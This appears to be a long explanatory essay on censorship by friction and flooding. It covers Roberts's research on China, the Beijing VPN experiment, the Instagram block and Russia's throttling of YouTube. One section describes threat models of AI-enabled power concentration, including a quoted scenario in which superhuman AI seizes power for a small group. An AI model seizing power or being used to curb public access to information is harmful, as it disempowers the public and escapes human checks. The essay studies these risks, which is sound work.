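# How AI could concentrate power through friction, distraction and flooding rather than force

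## Fear, friction and flooding: three ways to control a population

In July 2024 Russia's communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, began slowing down YouTube, the country's most popular video platform, instead of blocking it. By January 2025 YouTube's share of Russian internet traffic had dropped from 43 percent to between 6 and 12 percent, as Epifanova reported in *Throttling of YouTube Shows That Russia Is Getting Better at Online Censorship* (2025).

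Governments that work this way leave unwelcome information available but make it tedious to get, or they distract the public with other things. How much control can a ruler gain from these methods, with little force and few bans? And could capable artificial intelligence (AI) make them cheap and thorough enough for a small group to gain or keep power with no effective check?

Engineers use the term "throttling" for deliberately slowing a service while keeping it reachable. It is one of many methods of censorship. In her *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2017), Margaret Roberts, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, divided the Chinese government's methods into fear, friction and flooding.

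Fear works as a form of control because people expect punishment. For example, a reporter who hears that a colleague has gone to prison over an article may quietly drop her own piece on the same subject. According to Roberts, the Chinese authorities use fear mostly against journalists, activists, entertainers, academics and people with large online followings. An ordinary person who complains about politics online faces a small risk of punishment.

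Friction makes information or an action harder to reach, without forbidding it, by requiring extra time, money or effort. Suppose someone in Shanghai clicks on a link to a foreign newspaper and gets an error message. To read the article, she would have to find, install and perhaps pay for a virtual private network (VPN), which routes her traffic through a server elsewhere, so she closes the tab. The error comes from the Great Firewall, which blocks selected foreign websites from Chinese connections and is Roberts's standard example of friction. Deleting some of the posts on a subject, pushing a search result down the page and throttling a service have a similar effect. The Chinese government throttled Google after a dispute in 2010. The definition also covers actions unrelated to reading, such as getting a permit from an office that opens two mornings a week.

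Flooding means publishing large amounts of material to dilute, crowd out or confuse what others say. In China, Roberts testified, newspapers receive instructions to coordinate their articles during major meetings and other sensitive periods. A man who opens his news app in the week of a local scandal might then find the same upbeat story about a party meeting in every paper. While friction makes the unwelcome story harder to reach, flooding makes everything else easier to reach. It also forces readers to do more work to sort good information from bad.

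Distraction means drawing people's attention away from an unwelcome subject, and flooding is one way to do it. A government can also distract people while publishing almost nothing, for instance by announcing an unpopular decision on the day of a cup final. Conversely, a flood of contradictory accounts of a plane crash may keep everyone's attention on the crash and leave them unable to tell what happened. Roberts uses the words more loosely, and described flooding as censoring through distraction in an interview with Farrell, *China is weaponizing online distraction*.

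Unlike friction and flooding, fear works only on people who know about the threat, so a government that rules by fear has to publicize what it forbids. Friction works even on people who don't know anyone is interfering. "You don't need to be aware that something is censored," Roberts said in an interview with Chen, *Molly Roberts on Censored* (2020); the information only has to be hard enough to reach that people give up.

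### Why small costs matter

Anyone who really wants to get past the Great Firewall can do so in an afternoon, so why would it keep a population uninformed?

People have far more to read than time to read it, and Roberts's *Censored* (2018) treats them as "rationally ignorant". Learning about politics takes time away from work, family and sleep, and one citizen who learns more can seldom change anything as a result. Most people therefore have good reason to remain ignorant of most things and read only what seems worth the trouble. If someone makes a story slightly harder to read, some readers will no longer find it worth the trouble, and they can turn to something else without deciding to avoid it.

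How many readers drop out depends on the elasticity of demand, which is usually measured as the percentage change in use divided by the percentage change in cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site becomes 10 percent more expensive to reach. If visits fall by 30 percent, the elasticity is −3 and demand is elastic; if they fall by 2 percent, it is −0.2 and demand is inelastic. Annoyance has no good unit, so with friction the idea is useful mainly for sorting cases. Someone who wants ten minutes of amusement will quickly give up on a video that is hard to reach, because many others would do, while someone who wants to know whether the smoke over the town is poisonous will put up with a great deal to find out. *Censored* accordingly treats demand for most political information as elastic in ordinary times and inelastic in a crisis.

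Chinese survey evidence fits this account. Roberts told the commission that only about 3 to 5 percent of urban residents reported using a VPN. Researchers asked people who knew about software for reaching blocked sites, such as VPNs, why they did not use it. Many answered that they had no reason to, did not know how, or found it too bothersome, and very few mentioned fear. People in an authoritarian state may be reluctant to tell a survey-taker that they are afraid, but the pattern of use also fits the account. Those who did reach blocked sites tended to be richer, younger and better educated, and to have some interest in foreign affairs. These are the people for whom getting around the blocks is easiest or the information is most valuable.

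Roberts also concludes that censors leave gaps on purpose. She defines porous censorship as censorship that people can get around with some effort or expense, and that the censor chooses to leave that way. That intention is hard to judge from outside, because the gaps look the same whether the censor tolerates them or cannot close them. Russia's treatment of YouTube seems to be a mixed case. Russia chose to throttle the site rather than block it fully, which Epifanova explains partly by the damage a full block might have done to other Google services, including Android, which runs on most Russian phones. But Roskomnadzor also tried to close the remaining gaps. By early 2025 it had blocked about 200 VPN services and several of the technical protocols VPNs rely on, and it planned to spend almost 60 billion rubles, about $600 million, on blocking them better.

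### From censorship to concentrated power

In her doctoral dissertation, *Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (2014), Roberts argued that companies, branches of government and other organised interests make information harder to get, just as governments do. She named two conditions that make this easy. The first is that only a few groups can collect the information, as when a manufacturer is the first to learn of a fault in its own product. The second is that those groups do not compete. When two rival ministries know the same secret, each may leak it to embarrass the other, and the public then learns it without having to search.

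This connects the study of censorship with a newer worry about power concentration, in which a small group gains control over decisions while the checks on it stop working. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs count a case as extreme only if an actor acquires power with the help of AI, uses it to severely disempower a majority of people, and entrenches the result so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Their list of ways to disempower a majority includes censorship and the curation of what people see, along with political, economic and military means.

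Researchers write threat models to judge whether something like this could happen. A threat model sets out, step by step, who could cause a harm, how, and under what conditions, so that critics can challenge each step separately. *Extreme power concentration*, an essay from the group EuroSafeAI, quotes one by the researcher Tom Davidson that has only three steps: humanity develops superhuman AI, a small group controls it, and the AI seizes power for the group.

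Davidson's example is a coup, the subject of Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Coups have always been vulnerable because, as the EuroSafeAI essay notes, they have needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers who could refuse and officials who could stall. Political scientists model coups as coordination games, in which each officer tries to back the side that the other officers will back. At some point, people have to choose openly between the old chain of command and the new one.

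Control by friction has no such moment. A soldier ordered to fire on a parliament knows that he faces a decision, but a network engineer applying a bandwidth limit may not. Nobody disobeys an order, because the technician who adjusts a traffic setting, the editor who runs an article sent by the ministry and the clerk who asks for one more form are all doing their jobs as usual. Nobody needs to break a law either. Since 2019, Russian law has required every internet provider to install state-controlled equipment that can intercept and manipulate traffic, as Human Rights Watch noted in *Russia* (2026).

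Each inconvenience also has an innocent explanation, since websites are often slow and forms are often badly designed. Stanford FSI's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, an account of her 2020 talk, describes the inconveniences as "easy to explain away". Roberts found in a survey of Chinese cities that only half of internet users knew that the Great Firewall existed, and she suggested that people who run into censorship may blame a fault in the network or their own computer.

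The Russian authorities also tried an innocent explanation. On July 12, 2024, the state-owned provider Rostelecom warned that technical problems with Google's equipment might slow YouTube, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Russia's YouTube slow down another blow to independent reporting* (2024). Google denied this, and cybersecurity experts said the same day that the authorities were slowing the site deliberately. On July 25, Aleksander Khinshtein, a member of the Russian parliament, said the slowdown was directed at the management of a foreign company that ignored Russian law. YouTube's traffic kept falling for months afterward. Deniability may spare a government some anger, but videos that won't load are just as tedious to watch when viewers know the government is responsible.

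*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, distinguishes three routes to such concentration: power grabs, economic forces and "epistemic interference", meaning the erosion of people's ability to understand what is happening and to act together in their own interest. Friction and flooding belong mostly to the third. The profile calls this route the least studied and judges that it probably would not produce extreme concentration by itself, though it could contribute. That judgement is an informed forecast, with no experimental evidence to support it.

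### Three claims to keep apart

Writers on this subject tend to conflate three claims that need different kinds of evidence: that governments use friction and flooding, that these tactics work, and that regimes rely mainly on them.

Showing that the tactics exist takes the least evidence. A leaked instruction, a network measurement or a politician's indiscreet remark is enough. Khinshtein's statement is evidence that YouTube was slowed. CPJ also cites a report by the news outlet Meduza that the authorities had told the largest telecom operators to expect a limit of 128 kilobits per second, which allows only low-resolution video.

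It is harder to tell whether the tactics work, because that requires estimating what people would have read or done otherwise. YouTube surely lost viewers because of the throttling, but the fall in its share of traffic doesn't show how many. Russians who switched to a VPN kept watching but no longer counted in the YouTube figure. Epifanova also reports that total Russian web traffic almost tripled during 2024, which would shrink the share of any service whose own traffic stayed the same.

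These tactics may keep people from an article without changing their opinion of the government or keeping them from a protest. Roberts told Chen that she had set out to study how censorship affects collective action but ended up writing about how it affects access to information, and that she could not say much about action or opinion. She did point to two studies by others that found effects on political views, one of a changed school curriculum and one in which researchers gave people a VPN. Much of the commentary on her work ignores the limit she described and treats lower readership as if it were obedience.

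The last claim is the boldest. In her dissertation, Roberts called friction and flooding the "primary mechanisms" by which states with high internet use can control the spread of information, and wrote that fear was neither the main method nor the most effective one. Rahayu (2020), in *A Critical Analysis On Margaret E. Roberts (2018), Censored*, disputes her treatment of fear. Roberts counts fear among the methods, and told the commission that punishments for speech had increased under Xi Jinping, but she denies that it is the main method.

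Part of the disagreement is over what "mainly" means. If it refers to the number of people affected, China relies mainly on friction, since nearly everyone encounters the Great Firewall and few go to prison for a post. But that number doesn't show how much a regime depends on each method. A regime could control almost everybody through friction and still depend on jailing a few hundred writers and organisers, if those few would otherwise have given the rest a reason to get around the firewall.

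Russia's recent conduct fits poorly with the bold claim. In February 2026 Roskomnadzor removed YouTube's address from the national directory that providers must use to find websites, which made the site unreachable without a VPN, as Strelnikov reported in *YouTube, WhatsApp blocked in Russia* (2026). That month the regulator also confirmed blocking 469 VPN services, according to Human Rights Watch. Since September 2025 Russians have faced fines for deliberately searching for "extremist" material online. For a Russian with a working VPN, the YouTube block is still friction in Roberts's sense, though more of it. The fines work through fear, and they apply to ordinary users as well as journalists.

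## How small costs keep people from information

Roberts argues that people read only what seems worth the trouble. In other words, someone looks for a piece of information only when v > c, where v is the value she expects from it and c is the cost of getting it. Both must be measured in the same unit, and the simplest is time, which makes v the longest she would spend getting the information.

Suppose ten people notice a headline about a mayor's finances. Three would wait up to one minute for the article to open, three up to two minutes, one up to three, one up to four, one up to 15, and the last, who has a contract with the city, up to an hour. If the article opens in half a minute, all ten read it. If a slow connection makes it take five minutes, only two do. Increasing the delay to 14 minutes stops nobody else, because both remaining readers are willing to wait at least 15.

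The ten would spend 9.1 minutes on average, almost twice the five-minute wait, but eight of them give up. Two keen readers account for most of that average, so it is a poor guide to how many people will wait. The effect of a longer wait depends on how many people would accept the old wait but not the new one. If F(c) is the share of people for whom the item is worth no more than c minutes, the share who read it is 1 − F(c), and lengthening the wait from c to c′ minutes removes a share F(c′) − F(c). A small increase therefore removes most readers if most of them barely care about the item, but hardly any if they all care a great deal.

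People have to guess how much information is worth before they read it. If a woman thinks there is a one in twenty chance that a foreign newspaper will tell her something worth an hour of her time, its expected value to her is three minutes. If she thought the chance was one in four, it would be 15 minutes. A censor can therefore keep her from reading the newspaper either by making it slower to reach or by leaving her with a low opinion of it. The low opinion tends to last, because she would have to read the newspaper to find out that she was wrong.

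Most of the effort of using a circumvention tool such as a VPN comes at the start, in finding and installing it. After that, a blocked article takes little more effort to read than any other. An hour of searching and set-up is worthwhile for a reader who expects to open a hundred blocked articles and thinks each is worth two minutes of her time. But if she weighs the hour against each blocked link as she meets it, she will never install the tool.

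Information can be hard to get even when no page is blocked. In her dissertation, Roberts distinguishes information that is hard to reach from information that is scattered until somebody collects it. The Chinese Communist Party keeps central counts of the protests in each province, but outsiders can hardly get them. American crime figures were scattered when she wrote. Most local agencies had to release their own counts but could choose whether to send them to the national database, so anyone who wanted a complete total had to assemble it. Reporters face these obstacles too, and a reporter with two days to write about road safety may drop the subject if the police ask for a fee and a month's wait. Readers then have no article to find.

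Roberts also expects the losses to multiply, because readers pass stories on. The eight people who gave up on the story about the mayor's finances would have told friends, and some of those friends would have written posts about it. With fewer posts, fewer people come across the story by accident, and those who do may take the lack of discussion as a sign that nobody cares.

### Google in China

Google research cited by Roberts found that slowing the search page by 400 milliseconds reduced the number of searches by 0.44 percent. The effect is small, but few people would notice a delay that short, let alone decide to search less because of it.

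Chinese users faced much longer delays after 2010. In January of that year, Google disclosed that hackers in China had broken into its systems and threatened to stop filtering its search results there. In March it began sending users in mainland China to its uncensored Hong Kong search site. The government blocked that site and throttled other Google services, so only about 25 percent of requests to Gmail and the social network Google Plus succeeded. If each attempt had an independent one-in-four chance of success, a user would need four attempts on average, and one user in ten would still not have connected after eight. Google's share of the Chinese search market fell from almost a quarter in 2010 to 3 percent in 2013.

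Throttling cannot explain all of that fall. The 25 percent figure is for email and a social network, while the market share is for search. The government had also blocked the search site to which Google was sending people, and the operator China Unicom had removed Google search from its platform. Chen and Yang (2018) write in *The Impact of Media Censorship* that people in China have been unable to reach almost all Google services since 2011. If so, Google was blocked, not just slow, for most of the period.

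Google also had a strong Chinese rival, Baidu, and some observers thought in 2010 that Google was already losing to it. Google's share might have shrunk even on a perfect connection. But a good substitute also makes friction more effective. Users who could easily switch to Baidu would keep trying to reach Google only if they preferred it enough to put up with a few failed attempts, and many surely didn't. We can't tell from market shares alone how much of the fall was due to the slow connection and how much to Baidu's own appeal.

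Roberts's informal conversations in China in the summer of 2010 help explain the mechanism. Most of the young people she interviewed who had used Gmail before January had switched to Chinese providers, and many did not know that the government was behind the slow speeds. None of the students she talked to had installed a VPN to keep using Google. A minority knew about the throttling and put up with it as a protest. For them, knowing the cause made using Google worth the nuisance.

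Roberts also describes the opposite case, in which information about Beijing's air pollution became easier to get. The American embassy measured the city's air every hour and published the results on Twitter, which the Great Firewall blocks. The official Chinese figures were consistently lower and never reached the "hazardous" level, which the embassy's often did. In 2010 some residents still described the worst days to her as foggy. Around the end of 2011 an environmental group, Green Beagle, began reposting the embassy's figures on a Chinese website that anyone could open. More than 1,500 petitions for better data followed, and in January 2012 the authorities promised to release it, but not until 2016. Green Beagle was also urging people to buy their own pollution monitors, so it was raising interest in the figures as well as making them easier to get.

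### The censors' weekend

Roberts found a cleaner test in the censors' working week. Their schedule affects how hard information is to reach, but has nothing to do with what people want to read.

Between March 2011 and July 2013, 120 Tibetans in China set themselves on fire, many of them in protest at Chinese rule. Censors quickly removed news of these events from nearly every website. Roberts collected a random sample of social media posts about the events before censors could delete them, and later found that about 80 percent had disappeared.

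She had no hour-by-hour record of those deletions. But data she gathered with Gary King and Jennifer Pan around the same time showed that censors deleted less at weekends. They usually removed a post on the day it appeared, and if they missed one on a Friday, they were most likely to remove it on Monday. A post about a Saturday protest therefore tended to stay up longer, which gave more people a chance to see it and write their own.

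Roberts counted the posts that followed each event and found significantly more after weekend events. She calls this a longer "burst" of discussion, but she measured the number of posts, not how many days the discussion lasted. The difference remained when she controlled for the protester's age, whether the protester was a monk, and the time since the previous event. She used a negative binomial regression, which suits counts that are mostly small but occasionally very large.

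This is a natural experiment. The protests weren't randomly assigned to days, but people that desperate were unlikely to plan around the censors' work schedule, and the events were no more common on one day than another. Weekday and weekend events should therefore be similar except in how fast the posts disappeared. Roberts points out that fear should also be the same every day, so it can't explain the difference.

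Weekends differ from weekdays in other ways, however. People have more free time on a Saturday and may post more about everything. Roberts controls for characteristics of the protester and the spacing of the protests, which would not remove a general weekend effect. A comparison with a harmless subject that censors ignore all week would show how large that effect is. Local police may also react more slowly at weekends and let more news out of the area. The sample is also small. If the events fell evenly across the week, only about 34 of the 120 came on a weekend, and a few widely discussed cases among them could shift the result.

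Roberts found the same pattern elsewhere, with weaker designs. During protests in July 2012 against a copper plant in Shifang and a waste-water pipeline in Qidong, heavier censorship in a city was followed by fewer new posts there the next day. During the anti-Japanese protests later that year, websites that censored more had less discussion. The website comparison in particular is weak evidence that deleting posts reduced discussion, because sites that censor heavily may attract people with less to say about politics.

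### Free access for students in Beijing

Roberts questioned 150 students at two Beijing universities in 2013. Only 8 percent often got past the Great Firewall, and most of the rest found doing so "too annoying". Their answers resembled those of city residents in general. If annoyance is the obstacle, students with a fast, free tool for getting past the firewall should start reading blocked news.

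Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested this with a field experiment. In November 2015 they recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two universities in Beijing, without mentioning censorship. They set aside 331 students who already used circumvention tools and randomly assigned the other 1,476 to four groups. One group of 313 received free access to a premium tool for 18 months. Another 650 students received the same access plus four months of encouragement to read foreign news. A third group of 328 received the encouragement without the tool, to check whether it had an effect by itself. The remaining 185 received neither.

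The tool took less than a minute to set up, ran automatically, and would normally have cost $25 a month. For the first two months, the encouragement consisted of newsletters that introduced blocked foreign sites and explained how their coverage differed from the domestic press. For the next two months, it consisted of four quizzes that each paid $2.50 for a right answer. Students could find the answers within minutes on the front page of the Chinese-language *New York Times*. The researchers logged which foreign sites the students visited through the tool, and the students knew this.

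Only 55 percent of the students given access alone ever activated the tool. When Chen and Yang used the same messages to give some students a free subscription to Youku, a Chinese video service, 86 percent activated it within a week, so general laziness about free offers doesn't explain the lower rate. Students who regularly used the circumvention tool spent about 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, mainly Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. They spent almost no time on foreign news sites, and fewer than 5 percent visited them regularly. Some may have read political material on Twitter, where encryption hid the pages from the researchers, but the group's total browsing did not rise when sensitive news broke.

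The newsletters made no visible difference to what students read, but the quizzes did. While the quizzes lasted, encouraged students who had activated the tool spent 5.6 minutes a week on the Chinese *New York Times*. After the payments stopped, the encouraged group as a whole still spent 3.4 minutes a week more there than the group with access alone, counting students who had never activated the tool as zero. Among active users the difference was 6.7 minutes. Their reading also followed the news, rising to more than two and a half times its usual level in the week when the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore wealth, became public.

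Accounts of the experiment give different numbers. In a January 2018 draft, Chen and Yang wrote that encouraged students spent 435 percent more time on foreign news sites after the encouragement ended. They dropped that percentage from the introduction of their September version. It is a poor measure when the starting point is close to zero, since an extra 3.4 minutes a week is a 435 percent increase if students began at 47 seconds. The starting point was not always so low. The American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019) reports that during the 50th anniversary of the Cultural Revolution, encouraged students averaged 9 minutes on the *New York Times* and those with access alone averaged about 2.

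Reported sample sizes differ depending on who is counted and whether the figure is rounded. Of the 1,807 recruits, 1,372 completed the final survey, including some students who already had tools for bypassing censorship and so were not randomly assigned. The Stanford research centre SCCEI rounds this to 1,400 in *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, its summary of the published article. The article's abstract (Chen and Yang 2019, *American Economic Review*) states the same four main findings as both drafts, so the conclusions did not change with the numbers.

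When the free access ran out, about 23 percent of the encouraged group paid $4.50 a month to keep it. Fewer than 1 percent of the students who had never had the tool bought it at that price. But many students in both the encouraged and access-only groups evidently wanted the tool for Google and entertainment rather than political news. Nearly 21 percent of the students given access alone also intended to renew, though they had read almost no political news. Actual renewals were significantly higher in the encouraged group.

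### Low demand, and how it changed

The cost of opening a foreign newspaper was close to zero for the students with free access, and they still didn't open one, so v in the decision rule must have been very low. A censor needs only small obstacles to deter readers with so little interest. Chen and Yang conclude that low demand is a large part of why Chinese censorship works.

Chen and Yang think demand was low because students underestimated what they were missing. Nearly all the students knew that censorship existed, but they disagreed about how much it removed. Chen and Yang asked them to rate, from 0 to 10, how much more they would learn from a foreign report after reading a domestic one on the same event. Students who already used circumvention tools gave higher ratings than the others. The encouraged students raised their ratings during the experiment, while the control group did not.

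Chen and Yang model this as a "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A player can take a known payoff or pull the lever, whose average payoff she doesn't know. If her first guess about that average is low enough, she never pulls the lever and never learns that the guess was wrong. A small payment to try it a few times can change her behaviour permanently. The quizzes worked much like that payment, but the fit between model and data doesn't prove that learning was the cause. Chen and Yang acknowledge that students may also have formed a habit, or got past a one-time mental hurdle that had kept them from trying.

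Fear is another possible explanation. Chen and Yang doubt that it was the main obstacle, since $2.50 was enough to get students to visit a blocked newspaper, and few would take a serious risk for that amount. They also note that 77 percent of the men and 62 percent of the women visited pornographic sites through the tool, even though it logged their browsing. This argument is good but not decisive, because someone may worry more about a record of political reading than about one of pornography, and a friendly quiz from a research team could have made the newspaper feel safer.

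Reading the news changed what students knew and thought. On seven questions about recent events that the domestic press had not covered, those with access and encouragement got 0.9 more right. Their trust in the central government was 1.58 points lower on a ten-point scale. They expected the Chinese economy to grow by 5.92 percent in 2017, about 0.9 points less than the other students did. Not all their forecasts improved, since they became too optimistic about American growth. The share planning to apply to graduate schools abroad rose by 13.5 percentage points, from 21.1 percent. But they did not report protesting or voting in local elections more than the other students did.

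### From one student to the next

Even a few readers would worry a censor if they told everyone they knew. Chen and Yang measured how information spread between roommates, who usually lived four to a room. Among untreated students, 56 percent of those with no treated roommate could answer a question about the Panama Papers, compared with 78 percent of those with one.

That story was unusually famous, so to get a general rate, Chen and Yang fitted a simple model in which a student can learn about an event either by reading or from a roommate who knows about it. They estimate that having a roommate who browses foreign news and knows about an event makes a student 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it too. SCCEI and the introduction of the September version both give that figure, but the body of the September version gives 11.8 percent as the rate across 11 events for roommates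 without access. On either figure, students who read about an event usually didn't pass the news on to a roommate. People who have never heard of an event don't know to ask about it, and those who have heard of it tend to assume that everyone else has too.

Chen and Yang used these estimates to simulate the effects on the whole student body. In the simulation, free access alone raises the share of students who know about the Panama Papers by only 3 percentage points. Free access with encouragement raises the share to 98 percent, and it stays above 90 percent after the subsidy ends. This lasting effect depends on the assumption that 72 percent of newly exposed students would pay to keep their access. In the experiment, 23 percent of the encouraged group renewed, or 52 percent counting those who said they would buy another tool. The simulation also leaves out any government response, although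 the government would probably notice such a large increase in access.

### Would other people behave the same way?

Most of the participants attended one of the best universities in China, where 22 percent of the recruits already used circumvention tools, compared with 3.4 percent at the other university. Chen and Yang think the effects on an average citizen could be smaller, because elite students are curious and good with technology and so are easier to interest. They also think the effects could be larger, because elite students are already well informed and stand to gain from the existing system, which leaves less room for news to change their minds. The experiment offers some support for larger effects, since the treatment changed students more if they came from poorer families, if their parents were not party members, or if they had known little about politics at the start. The researchers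 ask for caution about these comparisons because they made so many.

It may therefore be harder to get most Chinese people to read foreign news than it was with these students, and easier to influence those who do. This is a guess based on subgroups of one student sample, and the experiment did not include other groups, such as factory workers or pensioners.

The timing of the experiment also matters. Chen and Yang describe 2016 and 2017 as unusually eventful, so foreign newspapers had more than usual to offer. When the experiment began, no Chinese law explicitly regulated the use of VPNs, but the cybersecurity law passed in late 2016 was a sign that this might change. A reader who now sees a legal risk in using a VPN faces a bigger obstacle than the students did, and if she has never read a foreign newspaper, she has no more reason than they had to overcome it.

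The low demand may also be peculiar to people who grew up behind the firewall. Yang told the American Economic Association that a generation of students had known only a blocked internet, and he suspected that this kept their interest in foreign information low. Russians who had watched YouTube for years before the authorities slowed it knew what they were losing. So did Chinese users of Instagram. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), Hobbs and Roberts found that China's sudden block of Instagram in 2014 drove many of them to circumvention tools. The Beijing result is a better guide to how people respond when they lose access to sites they have never used than to sites they already depend on.

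Later work suggests one reason Chinese readers do not take a block as a sign that the hidden material is valuable. In *Normalization of Censorship* (2025), Tony Zirui Yang combined data on censored content with experiments. According to Poli Sci Data's summary, he found that censoring everyday, non-political material makes censorship look normal and less severe. Readers have little reason to seek out a blocked page if it is as likely to contain gossip as a scandal.

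That study examines how people react to censorship, but it does not repeat the test of giving them a way around it. Chen and Yang (2019) put their data in a public archive, so anyone can check the calculations, but only a new experiment could show whether other people would respond as these students did. Such an experiment would be hard to run in China, where Chen and Yang met "severe political pressure" at the second university and stopped recruiting early.

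## Why a partial barrier can serve a ruler better than a ban, and when rulers ban anyway

Many Chinese readers never look at blocked pages because they have no reason to think the pages are worth the trouble. A notice that the authorities have removed something may give them one. A ruler choosing between a slow connection and an open ban must therefore consider how people react when they realize something is being censored.

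### The price of being noticed

In her dissertation, Roberts tested how writers and readers react to censorship. To study writers, she sampled 2,000 bloggers on one Chinese site and collected about 150,000 of their posts before the censors could delete any. She kept the 516 bloggers who had lost at least one post and still had a blog. For each, she picked one deleted post at random and compared the five posts before it with the five after. A statistical model sorted the texts into 50 topics according to which words tended to appear together.

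Bloggers hardly turned to safer subjects after losing a post, which suggests that the loss did not frighten them. Among bloggers whose deleted post was mainly political, no single topic became significantly more or less common, and the combined share of political topics fell by about 1 percent. Two people read a random sample of the posts and found no significant change in how critical the posts were of the government. The average gap between posts grew by a day, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from no change.

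These were ordinary people who kept blogging. Roberts excluded anyone whose whole blog had disappeared, because she couldn't tell whether the authorities or the owner had closed it. This may have left out the most frightened bloggers. She also couldn't confirm that the others had noticed the deletion. Famous bloggers, whom the authorities are more likely to arrest, might react differently.

To study readers, she ran an experiment with the 150 Beijing students she questioned in 2013. Each had five minutes to browse a list of blog posts on four sensitive subjects, including protests against a chemical plant and a rape case involving an official's son. For some students, the first post they opened on a randomly chosen subject led to the error page the site shows for deleted posts. These students were more likely than the others to click on another post about that subject next, and they opened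 more posts about it overall. They were also more likely to say the government should censor less.

Part of this effect may have nothing to do with censorship. A student who gets an error page still hasn't read the story, so she may try the next post about it simply because she still wants to read it. Roberts found that the effect was strongest among students who blamed censorship and not significant among those who blamed a technical fault or the blogger, which suggests that students were curious about the censorship or annoyed by it. But only about a third of the students gave an explanation other than censorship, which makes an effect among them hard to detect, and students who suspect censorship may care more about politics to begin with. The next post was also one click away, whereas a real censor would have removed most of the other posts too.

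A ruler can also get people used to censorship. According to PoliSciData, people in Tony Zirui Yang's experiments on the censorship of everyday material also objected less to the regime itself. Yang (2024) argues in *Essays on Censorship and Public Opinion in Authoritarian Regimes* that getting used to censorship in this way helps autocracies keep public support. If he is right, visible censorship harms a ruler most when it affects something people are used to having.

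### The Instagram block

On September 26, 2014, protesters in Hong Kong began a sit-in over changes to the territory's elections. Three days later the Chinese government blocked Instagram on the mainland, reportedly because it feared that photographs of police using tear gas would spread there. Most mainland users had little interest in politics and used Instagram to look at friends' pictures and follow celebrities.

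In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, Hobbs and Roberts measured what these users did next. Some users tag their posts with a location, and anyone who posted from mainland China after the block must have used a circumvention tool. The sample contained an average of 6,368 users a day with posts tagged there before the block and 3,376 afterward, so about 47 percent left and the rest found a way round it. The app VPN Express rose from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China on September 28 to the sixth the next day.

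A sudden block leads people to adopt circumvention tools such as VPNs, which also open everything blocked earlier. Hobbs and Roberts call this the gateway effect. China had blocked Twitter since 2009, but on the day it blocked Instagram, the rate at which people on the mainland opened new Twitter accounts jumped by more than 600 percent. Daily views of the Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that China blocked, most of them political, rose by about 160,000. On the second day, the pages that gained most included the list of websites blocked in China and the pages on several party leaders and on the man who stood in front of the tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989. Experienced VPN users had presumably read those pages long before, so the extra views probably came from newcomers. However, the Wikipedia counts cover readers worldwide, not just those in mainland China.

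The number of Twitter users in mainland China did not jump during the first two days of protest, and the number in Hong Kong, where Instagram still worked, did not jump at all. This suggests that the protests themselves did not draw people to Twitter.

Instagram lost half its mainland users. Those who stayed wanted the same things as before, but they also gained access to the rest of the internet. This differs from the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something makes more people want to see it.

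Hobbs and Roberts explain the decision with a simple model borrowed from the economics of crime. If we measure everything in one unit and ignore attitudes to risk, it says that a person gets past a block when

b > pP + C + F,

where b is the value to her of everything behind the block, p is the chance of punishment, P is how bad the punishment would be, C is the recurring nuisance of using the tool, and F is the one-time effort of finding and learning it. Suppose a woman values blocked news sites at 10 minutes of her time, F is 60 minutes, C is 5 and nobody punishes VPN users. She won't bother, since 10 is less than 65. If the government then blocks Instagram, which she values at 90 minutes, b rises to 100 and she installs a VPN. From then on F is zero for her, and 10 minutes' worth of news is enough to justify the remaining nuisance of 5.

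Hobbs and Roberts estimate very roughly that 8 to 16 million people got past the Instagram block. Even if each of the 160,000 extra Wikipedia views came from a different one of them, only 1 or 2 percent looked at a blocked page that day. Almost 80 percent of the first accounts that new Twitter users followed were about entertainment or sport. This fits the Beijing experiment, in which students with free access mostly ignored foreign news. The gateway effect matters politically because so many people get past the block, even though few of them go looking for politics.

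Some of the effect lasted. After the dissident and Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo died in July 2017, Hobbs and Roberts checked the join dates of Twitter users who were tweeting about him in Chinese. About three times as many had joined in the week of the Instagram block as in an average week of the previous two months. Total sign-ups that week had been about six times the usual number, so each newcomer was about half as likely as an ordinary new user to be tweeting about Liu almost three years later.

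The block may still have made sense if the government's main worry was that pictures from Hong Kong would spread that week. Halving Instagram's audience may have mattered more to it than several million people starting to use VPNs. The government may also have tried to curb VPN use afterward. VPN providers reported disruptions from November 2014, and Beijing reportedly upgraded the firewall in January 2015. Hobbs and Roberts can't show that the Instagram block was the reason.

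In an interview with the Open Technology Fund, a US-funded organisation that supports circumvention tools, Hobbs and Roberts gave four conditions that make a gateway effect more likely: the censorship is sudden, the platform is addictive and has few substitutes, the way round the block also gives access to other censored material, and people run little risk of punishment. China's treatment of Google met few of these conditions. Users had Baidu, and the government slowed Google for years before blocking it completely. Hobbs and Roberts date the complete block to 2014, later than Chen and Yang do. They suggest that the delay may have been meant to wean people off Google without giving them a reason to install a VPN.

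A partial barrier can also set off a gateway effect if it arrives suddenly and everyone notices it. The interview gives the example of Uganda, where a tax on social media led many users to look for circumvention tools, although anyone who paid could still use the sites. The evidence from other countries shows only that people looked for a tool, which is the first step. *Censorship is Futile* (2014) found that searches for such tools spiked after blocks in Pakistan and Turkey. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found a similar spike in Italy on the first working day after its ban on ChatGPT, but the extra searches ended within three days. Italians had little reason to fear punishment, and many had probably found what they needed.

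### Why a ruler might want his opponents to read

Hobbs and Roberts treat people who get past a block as a loss to the government. Heo and Zerbini (2026), in *Segment and Rule*, describe conditions under which a ruler gains from letting some people through. Their formal model shows what could happen under certain assumptions but does not measure what any government does.

In the introductory example, each citizen either complies with the ruler or refuses. The regime is equally likely to be good or bad, and complying is worth 1 to her if it is good and 0 if it is bad. Refusing is worth θ, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher the more she dislikes the regime. She could find out for certain whether the regime is good by reading a foreign newspaper. The ruler decides how hard the newspaper is to reach, and he has to make it equally hard for everyone because he can't tell who likes him.

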